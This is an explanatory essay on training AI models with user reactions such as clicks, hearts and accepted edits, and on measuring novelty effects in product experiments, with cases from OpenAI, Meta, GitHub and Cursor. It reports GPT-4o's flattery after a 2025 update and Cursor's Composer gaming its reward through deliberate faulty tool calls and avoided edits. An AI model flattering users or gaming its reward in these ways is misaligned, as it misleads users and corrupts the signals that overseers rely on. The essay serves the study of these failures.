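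Users' liking for agreement may last longer than their liking for novelty. Shapira and colleagues found that, on 30–40% of their test questions, reward models scored replies that repeated the user's mistake higher on average than replies that corrected it. They suggest that raters may prefer supportive replies or may share the mistake themselves. For the second reason, they conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. This is always the case with user reactions, and a user who doesn't discover the mistake will be just as pleased each time the assistant confirms it.

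Removing the effect of novelty from feedback can even make the assistant less useful. Suppose a flattering style of comment on business plans gets 50 points of approval for usefulness, 10 for flattery, and none for novelty, because users have long been used to it. A new, blunt style gets 55 for usefulness and 6 for novelty. The blunt style wins by 61 to 60, so the company trains the assistant to use the more useful style, but only because of the novelty points. If the company removes exactly those points, the flattering style wins by 60 to 55.

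## What happened when companies trained assistants on user reactions

OpenAI, Meta, GitHub and the code editor company Cursor have all described training products on what users clicked, accepted or complained about. In every case, the model picked up at least one habit that the company did not want. None of these accounts shows how users' reactions changed with repeated exposure, so any judgment about whether novelty contributed depends on when each problem appeared, what the habit was, and whether long-standing users would have rewarded it too.

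### OpenAI's flattering update

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April 2025 update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

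A reward can lose influence when another reward's weight rises, even if its own weight stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while a reward based on clicks scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the click reward has a weight of 0.1, the frank reply still leads by 0.15 points, but at a weight of 0.5 the flattering reply leads by 0.05.

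Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to chat with the model, and ran an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this. The company decided to trust the users' reactions.

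*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known inside OpenAI as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that summarised the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success.

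The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

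This fits a lasting bias as well as it fits a novelty effect. If ChatGPT warmly approves of a user's plan to quit a job, the user is pleased at once and may learn only months later that the plan was bad. The feedback is short-term because the consequences come late, even if the user enjoys the hundredth compliment as much as the first. OpenAI's list of harms includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and most of the harms on it are delayed in this way.

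The timing of the complaints doesn't establish whether fading novelty caused them. A heavy user could easily have received twenty flattering replies in one weekend and grown sick of them, as a novelty effect would predict. But users in the A/B test also had time to tire of HH, since OpenAI needed at least several days to see that they were returning more often. The reactions may have differed because the critics after the release were, according to the Times investigation, OpenAI's most vocal users, and a model can please the average user while infuriating a minority. Once everyone had the update, users could also compare replies, and they may have valued the compliments less after seeing that others got them too.

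Side-by-side comparisons would not have prevented the problem. They cancel the effect of excitement about a launch, but a user who likes flattery will still pick the more flattering reply. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, quoted by the blogger ziyunli, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these comparisons showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

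Some people kept liking GPT-4o long after its release. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement in early 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The model was by then more than a year and a half old, so novelty can't explain their loyalty. However, they were a tiny, self-selected group, and they were using a different version of GPT-4o from the April update.

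OpenAI later worked directly to reduce flattery. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that, by the company's own measurements, the share of flattering replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Because the drop came from this work, it doesn't show whether users would have tired of the flattery if it had stayed.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Meta's study of heart reactions is more informative because it varied only the weight given to user reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but each with a different weight on the predicted chance that a response would get a heart. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

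| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the gains amount to roughly 100 extra hearts per million replies for the moderate version and 280 for the aggressive one. The 95% confidence intervals for the relative gains are 0.7% to 19% and 19% to 37%, respectively. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent. One enthusiastic user may have given many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

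The helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to every score would not affect training, but it would reduce the larger drop to only 2%. The difference in points is more meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points implies that a rater would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss on any one reply, though it applies across the whole range of prompts.

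The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Reply length hardly changed. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. In one example, a user said hello and the model replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish.

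The goodbyes came from the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Novelty is a poor explanation for this, because people tend to react as they leave, whether they are new to the app or have used it for years. The model learned that farewells attract hearts, but the two occur together because both come at the end of a pleasant chat.

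Goodbyes can't account for much of the 28% increase in hearts, however. If replies with "bye" earn hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone matters most.

Novelty could well have helped the warmer tone, since users had been talking to a cooler version. In the four-week UK trial, the lead of warm assistants in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points to 4. If the gain in hearts shrank in the same proportion, 28% would settle at about 10%. This is only an illustration, because ratings and hearts are different measures, but the result could depend heavily on the length of the test. Han and colleagues did not report how long their test ran or whether the gain changed from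 day to day.

Two of their other results show that the reward model could predict how users would react soon after a change, but they don't rule out a fading effect. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. On 5,000 conversations from after its training data ended, when given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. If novelty had raised the number of hearts in both the training data and the live tests, the predictions would be just as accurate, and a company would still overestimate how much users would approve once the novelty faded.

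For the two versions trained on hearts, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, while the actual rate rose by only 9.7% and 28%. A partly faded novelty bonus would produce such a shortfall, but so would over-optimisation, and both gaps are within the margin of error.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

The other Meta group, Nie and colleagues, repeated the cycle of training and release, building 15 versions of their model for chat characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. They compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each side. They measured *breadth*, the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and *depth*, the amount of engagement per user among users who engaged at all.

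The table also gives the new version's *win rate*, which is how often the reward model rated its reply above the previous version's. The team calculated this separately for prompts from real users and from internal testers.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
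| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements on both measures, although version 8's breadth fell slightly, well within the margin of error. Depth also needs some caution. It leaves out people who never engaged, so a version that attracts more casual users can lower the average even if nobody chats less.

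Version 12 was the clear failure. When judging replies to users' prompts, the reward model strongly favoured version 12's, but users engaged no more often than before, and those who did engage did so less. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, meaning that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest gain in breadth. The warning sign in version 12 may have been the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 percentage points, compared with 11 for version 14.

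Novelty doesn't explain version 12's failure. Version 12 was as new to its users as the versions before and after it, and any novelty bonus should have raised engagement during the seven days. Its failure also shows that a new version doesn't automatically get a large novelty bonus.

Some of the successful versions are better candidates for a novelty effect, because they came with new features. Version 9 let users ask a character for a picture, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as version 9's whole gain. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for a further gain of 2.1%. A seven-day test can't show whether people came back because the pictures were new or because pictures make these chats better.

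The long-run record also gives little evidence of whether the gains lasted. If each version's gain was permanent and the gains multiplied, the eight launches together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. A smaller rise in actual engagement would suggest that some gains had faded, as in the predicted cycle of styles. The team published a rising curve of total engagement but noted that model updates were not its only cause. Growth from other causes could hide fading gains, so the curve can't be used to test for them.

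### The rise and fall of emoji

To an outside observer, the predicted cycle would look like a style that spreads and then recedes, and emoji use by Meta's characters seems to fit. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp rise in versions 11 and 12, followed by a return to more moderate levels.

But users don't appear to have caused the fall. The team noticed that version 12 used emoji aggressively and that engagement had dropped, so it changed the instructions for annotators and the mix of training data. Users might have tired of the emoji, but many other changes in version 12 could also have lowered engagement.

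The rise itself is uncertain. In the report's appendix, the share of replies with emoji is 27.8% for version 1, 10.3% for version 9, 20.2% for version 10, 15.9% for version 11 and 16.7% for version 12. These figures show no peak at versions 11 and 12, and they stop before the supposed decline. The team may have measured the peak on a different set of prompts.

An experiment by the same team shows that emoji can become more common during training even when they are not directly rewarded. The researchers removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to imitation, because a language model tends to copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation. A feature that becomes more common during training on user data is therefore not necessarily one that users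 liked, for its novelty or for any other reason.

### Four biases in the reactions

Nie and colleagues found that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards, and attributed this to four biases. One is *delayed feedback*, in which users reward a final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so the reward model learns to score long answers above questions. Another is *ending bias*, which arises because users often click thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. The reward model then learns to score flattery highly, which Nie and colleagues link to OpenAI's experience.

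When the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies across types of conversation, the reward model can score the type of conversation instead of the reply. *Confounding context* similarly lets it score the user's mood in earlier turns.

None of these four biases depends on novelty. A user in their thousandth conversation will still reward the final answer more than the question that made it possible. If a company discarded every reaction from each user's first month, all four biases would remain in the data.

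User reactions carried some information about quality. In a small study by the team, models that predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversation mostly matched the reward model based on trained annotators on which versions were better. The trouble came from using reactions as a training target, because training then pushes the assistant toward cases in which reactions and quality differ.

### Why reward models went out of date

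Meta's report also contains the most detailed published figures on how the accuracy of reward models changes over time. The team collected preferences in four batches between September and December 2024 and, after each batch, retrained its reward model on the old and new data together. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators who had judged replies in recorded conversations, where random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

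| Model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model scored about 73% on the newest batch it had trained on, but 56–62% on later batches. In live chats, the scores were 61–67% on the newest batch and 50–55% on later ones.

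Users growing tired of a style could cause such a drop. If people liked exclamations such as "mind blown" in September and were sick of them by December, a model trained in September would keep giving those exclamations high scores. But the labels in this table came from trained annotators whose instructions hardly changed, so they can't show whether users' tastes changed. The annotators themselves could have grown tired of the characters' habits, since they read so many of the replies.

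The last row of the table is evidence against this. If annotators had reversed their opinion of the same kinds of replies, a single model could not easily match both the old and the new labels. The December model matched 74.2% of the labels in both the September and the December batches. It might have recognised the period from details of the conversation and applied different standards to each, but a simpler explanation is that the batches contained different kinds of choices.

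The sudden drop also fits poorly with gradual boredom. The September model's score fell to 57.2% on the October batch and was still about the same, at 57.5%, in December. If tastes had drifted steadily, it should have kept falling.

The conversations and the models certainly changed between September and December. The team released versions 10, 11 and 12, introduced pictures that characters sent on their own, and kept replacing its sample of user prompts. In December, annotators were choosing between replies that the September versions would rarely have written. A reward model may have learned to pick the better of two September replies without learning anything that helps it choose between two December ones.

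Part of the gap may come from differences between batches rather than the passage of time. Annotators, prompts and candidate models are more alike within a batch than across batches, so any model will do better on a batch it has trained on. Training a model only on the December batch and testing it on September's would help check this. If its score dropped just as much, "ageing" would be the wrong word for the gap. The table has no such comparison because the team always added new data to old.

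The later scores of 56–58% on a new batch may be no better than those of a model that had never learned from the characters' data, though noise in the labels makes these scores look especially poor. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. A reward model not trained on these preferences agreed with one randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time. When all three annotators agreed, it matched them 67% of the time.

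Most of the drop more likely came from changed prompts and models than from changing taste, which may have played a smaller part. Fresh data would help in either case. But a company that blamed the drop on bored users might discard reactions that were still accurate for the older kinds of conversation.

### Coding tools trained on accepted edits

Reactions to code reflect usefulness more closely than reactions to chat do. A programmer who accepts a suggestion has to work with it afterwards, and bad code usually fails or gets deleted. Charm also matters less in code than in a chat about someone's day.

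GitHub's Copilot tool suggests code as a programmer types. *The road to better completions*, published by GitHub, explains that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub therefore began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept, along with other measures.

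A newer GitHub model raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also responded 35% faster, so programmers may have accepted some suggestions only because they arrived in time. During reinforcement learning, an early version wrote longer completions padded with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for these.

Cursor trained its own autocomplete tool, Tab, directly on what users accepted and rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

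$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) \;=\; p - 0.25$$

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer. Fewer dismissals are a real benefit, but a reader who saw only the 28% figure might think the tool had become 28% more useful.

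For Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks, Cursor uses signals that arrive later. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The agent's response time also fell by 10.3%, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

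Cursor's agent, Composer, learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make faulty tool calls when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

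Meta's reaction models had the opposite fault and undervalued clarifying questions. Whether a model asked too many questions or too few depended on how the company turned users' behaviour into a score, and had little to do with how familiar users were with the product.

Cursor's team argues that cheating is harder to hide from real users, because people trying to finish a job notice when the tool fails. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but much less so for flattery, which users may enjoy without noticing that it has misled them.

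Releasing a new version every few hours also changes how novelty would affect feedback, because users rarely experience a dramatic launch and the latest data soon reflects any decline in enthusiasm. But most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, too early to show that the edit may be gone by the next week, or that a habit of the assistant's that programmers tolerate at first may annoy them after a month. The team expects future agents to work for longer before users check on them, so that users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Such feedback would be rarer but a better guide to usefulness.

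### How far current products learn from reactions

Cursor stated in a March 2026 article that it was training a current model on responses from live users. But user responses are only one source of Composer's training. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. In some of these, the agent has to rebuild a deleted feature, and the program's own tests determine whether it has succeeded. These rewards can't contain a novelty effect, but Cursor found that training on so many artificial tasks could also lead to unexpected reward hacking. GitHub has also used a purpose-built grader to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, so a coding company can collect acceptance data without using it as the reward.

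OpenAI's intentions are less clear. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to make "better use of user signals", according to a memo that the Wall Street Journal obtained. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean more training on user feedback to boost engagement. The phrase could also mean filtering that feedback better, or giving long-term satisfaction the heavy weight that OpenAI had promised after the April rollback. The phrase doesn't show how much weight user reactions have in any current model.

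Meta's 2026 report describes its methods more precisely, but the last version tested dates from March 2025. The report is therefore good evidence of what happens when a company trains on engagement, but weaker evidence of how Meta trains its assistants now.

### Novelty, lasting bias or neither

The published cases often show whether long-standing users would also have produced a distortion, which would suggest a lasting bias, but they don't show whether the same users reacted less as they gained exposure, as we would expect if novelty were the cause.

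| Distortion | Evidence | Best classification |
|---|---|---|
| Goodbyes on Meta AI | Users give hearts as they leave, however long they have used the app | Lasting bias |
| Long answers preferred to clarifying questions in Meta's characters | Users reward the final answer | Lasting bias |
| Short suggestions in Copilot; avoided edits in Composer | The measure or the reward favoured them | Lasting fault in the measure |
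| More emoji during training at Meta | They spread even when the reward model couldn't see them | Neither; probably imitation |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Users returned more often, and OpenAI's main reward had been restraining it | Mostly lasting bias, perhaps with some novelty |
| Extra hearts for a warmer tone on Meta AI | People in the UK trial partly tired of warmth | Cannot tell |
| Engagement gains from pictures in Meta's characters | The tests lasted seven days | Cannot tell |

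None of the distortions in these cases is clearly a novelty effect. This is weaker evidence against novelty effects than it seems, because the companies were much more likely to notice other problems. An engineer can read a few dozen replies and notice that a model says goodbye to everyone, but a company has to follow the same users for weeks to detect a fading preference.

In a seven-day test, a team could easily miss that a gain is fading. Version 11 of Meta's characters raised breadth by 4.5% in such a test, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If that gain had been halving every month, it would still have been 3.8% at the end of the test, and the team would have recorded a success.

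## Measuring novelty effects in product experiments

Microsoft once tested a change to a button at the top of its msn.com homepage, making it open the mail program on the user's computer instead of the Outlook.com website. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) reported in *A Dirty Dozen* that clicks rose by 28% on the button and 27% on the one next to it, while navigation clicks on the whole page rose by 4.7%. Measures of satisfaction and retention did not change significantly, and the extra clicks on the mail button fell quickly from day to day. The team concluded that the change had confused people. Users who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, and they may have tried the one next to it to see whether other buttons had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test midway.

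This was a novelty effect, because the extra clicks faded as users learned what the button did, but probably nobody had enjoyed it. An assistant could produce the same pattern. If an update makes a model misread requests that the old version understood, users will send more messages until they learn to rephrase their requests. A company that counts continued conversation as approval will record the extra messages as a gain.

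### Declines with other causes

A shrinking daily effect suggests novelty but doesn't prove it, because users may no longer be seeing the change. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a one-time tip that suggested adding a favourite site to the new tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07%. Dmitriev and colleagues split the data by visit and found a large gain in the visit when the tip appeared, but no significant gain afterwards. They called this a novelty effect, but users couldn't have tired of a tip they saw only once.

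Day-of-week effects can also look like novelty effects. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) describes a program that LinkedIn used to flag novelty effects. Most teams had not expected the novelty effects it found. The program fits a smooth curve to the effects on the first seven days and raises a flag if the curve fits closely, moves in only one direction, and the largest and smallest daily effects clearly differ. But some changes work better at weekends, so a test that starts on a Saturday can produce the same falling curve as a novelty effect.

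A third cause is how a company adds up its data. Suppose a voice feature doubles the hearts a user gives on days they use it and has no effect on other days. Each user uses it on one day in five, at random. The company follows everyone who has tried the feature and counts all their hearts from the start of the test. On the first day, everyone in the data has just used the feature, so the gain is 100%. The gain over the first week is about 25% by Chen and colleagues' formula, and it eventually settles at 20%, although nobody's response to the feature has changed. The company can avoid this error by counting hearts per voice reply.

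### Starting people at different times

Google needed to measure slow changes in how people respond to the advertisements beside its search results. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google calls *ads blindness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explained in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that a long A/B test was not enough, because seasons and updates to other parts of the system kept changing the effect of the ads. These changes were often larger than the changes in users' habits. They found it basically impossible to remove these influences with a statistical model.

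They solved the problem by comparing people who saw the same version on the same day but had different histories. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, set out the simplest form of this design, with three random groups and two periods. Group 1 keeps the old version throughout. Group 2 gets the new version in both periods, and group 3 gets it only in the second. If $T_i^j$ is the average result for group $i$ in period $j$ while it has the new version, the effect of earlier exposure is

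$$\hat\delta_2 \;=\; T_2^2 - T_3^2$$

The superscripts label the period and are not powers. A negative result means approval falls with exposure, as in a novelty effect, and a positive result means it rises, as in a familiarity effect.

Suppose a company tests a playful style for its assistant and counts thumbs-ups per 100 replies. The numbers are invented.

| Group | First month | Second month |
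|---|---|---|
| 1: old style throughout | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2: playful style throughout | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 3: old style, then playful | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Approval in group 2 fell by 2.5 points, but boredom explains only part of the drop, because users who kept the old style also clicked less in the second month. The staggered comparison gives $5.5 - 7.0 = -1.5$. Among newcomers in the second month, the playful style has a 3-point advantage over the old one ($7.0 - 4.0$), the same as in the first month. Among people who have had it for a month, the advantage has shrunk by half, to 1.5 points.

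Groups 2 and 3 receive the same style in the same month, so a holiday, a rival's launch or a craze should affect both equally. Users in both groups have also had the same time to lose the habit of clicking. Comparing the two groups therefore controls for several influences that make reactions to an assistant hard to interpret.

Google used a more elaborate design to track how users' behaviour changed from day to day. Each day it drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of people who almost always saw the old version, and showed it the new one. It then compared the sample with people who had been seeing the new version all along. In ten such studies of changes to search ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. A typical study took about three months.

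Google also used a *post-period*, in which both groups of an A/B test get the same version after the test ends. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they saw during the test. A company could do the same with an assistant. When it launches a tested style to everyone, the people who had the style during the test and the people who have just received it form groups 2 and 3. The company only has to record who was in which group and compare their reactions over the following weeks.

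### Estimating the change from an ordinary test

Few companies want to run many groups with different starting dates. Sadeghi and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the two groups of a standard A/B test. It is a form of *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. With $T$ for the group that has the new version and $C$ for the group that keeps the old one,

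$$\hat\delta_2 \;=\; (T^2 - T^1) - (C^2 - C^1)$$

In the invented example this gives $(5.5 - 8.0) - (4.0 - 5.0) = -1.5$, the same answer as before. Subtracting the second bracket removes the general fall in clicking.

The two methods give different results when the season changes the appeal of the new version specifically. Suppose the second month is a school holiday, when people chat more for fun, and the playful style earns an extra point from everyone who sees it. Group 2 now averages 6.5 and group 3 averages 8.0. The staggered comparison still gives −1.5, but difference-in-differences gives −0.5 and misses most of the fading. If the holiday added 2 points, difference-in-differences would give +0.5, and the company would think users were starting to like the style more.

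Sadeghi and colleagues consider seasonal effects of this size rare. They suggest running the test for longer or repeating it at another time of year. Seasons may affect an assistant more than they affect most of Microsoft's products, because the same person may use it for homework in May and for holiday plans in July.

Another of their examples shows that the method detects a change in an effect without identifying its cause. After an update, a Microsoft application showed some users a special page about new features and showed other users the regular page with a small notice. Over the first three days, views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the group shown the special page, but by the third week there was no significant difference. The method detected a highly significant change in the first week. But the special page appeared only the first time someone opened the updated application,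 so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything.

The main advantage of difference-in-differences is precision. Let $n$ be the number of users in the test, $k$ the number of groups in the staggered design, $\sigma^2$ the variance of one user's result within a period, and $\rho$ the correlation between a user's results in two periods. With groups of equal size, the variances of the two estimates are

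$$\text{staggered: } \frac{2k\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{difference-in-differences: } \frac{8(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the difference-in-differences estimate has a variance of $4\sigma^2/n$. Comparing separate groups gives a variance of $6\sigma^2/n$ with three groups, but $30\sigma^2/n$ with the fifteen needed to trace a two-week test day by day, because each group then has few users. Difference-in-differences follows the same users over time, so lasting differences between them cancel out.

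Sadeghi and colleagues checked this by adding an artificial effect to real data and letting it decay at a rate of 0.333 a day. Over 1,000 simulations, difference-in-differences estimated the rate at 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. The staggered design gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, which is too imprecise to show how fast the effect was fading.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*. In their simulations at Huawei, new users kept entering the test, and difference-in-differences ignored everyone who arrived after the first day. Its confidence intervals were about 40% wider than those of Google's method. The team's own estimator combines comparisons between all the starting dates and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Its intervals were half as wide as those of Google's method.

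That gain depends on random starting dates, which the Huawei team assigned in its simulation. In a real test, the most frequent users usually enter first, so a company that simply compared early arrivals with late ones would be comparing frequent users with less frequent ones.

### Exposure counts and departing users

A chart of users' approval of a style against the number of times they have encountered it can show a strong novelty effect where none exists, because users decide how often they encounter the style.

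Suppose half of a company's users are light users who see two playful replies each and approve of 10% of them. The other half are heavy users who see twenty each and approve of 4%. Nobody's opinion changes. At the first and second exposures, both groups are in the data, and average approval is 7%. From the third exposure on, only heavy users remain, and approval drops to 4%, which falsely looks like a novelty effect. If heavy users had liked the style more than light users did, approval would have risen and falsely looked like a familiarity effect.

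Sadeghi and colleagues met this problem when they returned to the msn.com data. A chart by days of exposure showed the decline in total clicks more clearly than a chart by date, but the people with five days of exposure were probably the site's most loyal visitors. There were also fewer of them, so the estimates became less certain as exposure rose. The team instead divided each user's time in the test into two halves and applied difference-in-differences, which confirmed a statistically significant decline (p = 0.0083).

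Following only the users who reach twenty exposures would remove the false drop in the invented example, but the result would apply only to heavy users. A better solution is to randomise exposure. The company could use the playful style in a tenth of replies for some users and in all replies for others, then compare how both groups react to it a month later.

Random groups can still become unequal if people leave. Suppose each group has 100 users, and each user receives 100 replies a month. At first, 80 users give the playful style 10 thumbs-ups each and the other 20 give it none, so the average is 8. A month later, the 80 give only 8 thumbs-ups each and the other 20 have left. The average among those who remain is still 8, the same as among newcomers, so the staggered comparison shows no fading. Dividing by all 100 original users gives 6.4, which reveals the decline. Sadeghi and colleagues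 recommend counting missing users as zero for measures, such as clicks, where a zero makes sense.

User departures can also hide harm unrelated to fading novelty. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that added advertisements between programmes. The change drove users away, and the total number of clicks expected from each original user fell. This harm didn't show in ad clicks per active user, which rose in the first week and later returned almost to normal.

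### How much effects usually change

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared what companies know about effects over time. Most participants agreed that novelty effects are common, and that they usually change the size of an effect after the first few days but not its sign. They disagreed about whether this often leads to wrong decisions. One platform discards data from the first few days of every test, while some participants thought that novelty would rarely change a decision.

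Netflix provides the best evidence that early results are fairly reliable. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision to launch or reject a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft looked for tests in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

These results are less reassuring for a company that trains on reactions. A launch decision is yes or no, so it can stay the same even when the effect shrinks by half. Agreement would also have been likely if many of the changes at Netflix had little effect at any time. Two weeks may be long enough for the most short-lived novelty to pass, so the comparison provides little evidence about first-day reactions.

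In Pinterest's test of notification badges, the badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A team would have been right to conclude from the early result that badges helped, but wrong to choose them over a feature with a steady gain of 4%. A reward model also compares options when it ranks two styles, so it can make the same error.

Chen and colleagues found that three kinds of change were most prone to novelty effects at LinkedIn. The first is badges and notifications. The second is a big redesign that people explore in the first few days, which is probably the closest match to the launch of a new model. The third is a recommendation feature with a limited supply, such as one that suggests people the user may know. Its effect can fade because it has run out of good suggestions, even if users still like it.

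Other effects grow over time. On the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Participants in the workshop said that when a social network changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half of its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches only about 15% of that size after seven days, the length of Meta's tests of its chat characters.

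An effect can also rise and then fall slightly. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-week test on the Chinese messaging app WeChat with 1.3 million users. Half of them got shortcuts in the search box to small apps they had recently used. The effect on how many days a week people searched rose sharply for two weeks, then settled slightly lower. Extending the trend from the first two weeks would have greatly overestimated the later effect.

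Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic evidence about these patterns is public. Companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, good or bad, and to reserve long tests for their most important changes. The workshop's participants also thought published work exaggerates how often effects change sign, because reversals make more interesting reading.

### Changes that reverse

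Most of the known reversals involve the quality or relevance of what users see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected the Facebook and YouTube ranking results in the table, and Sigerson and colleagues later added the other two.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
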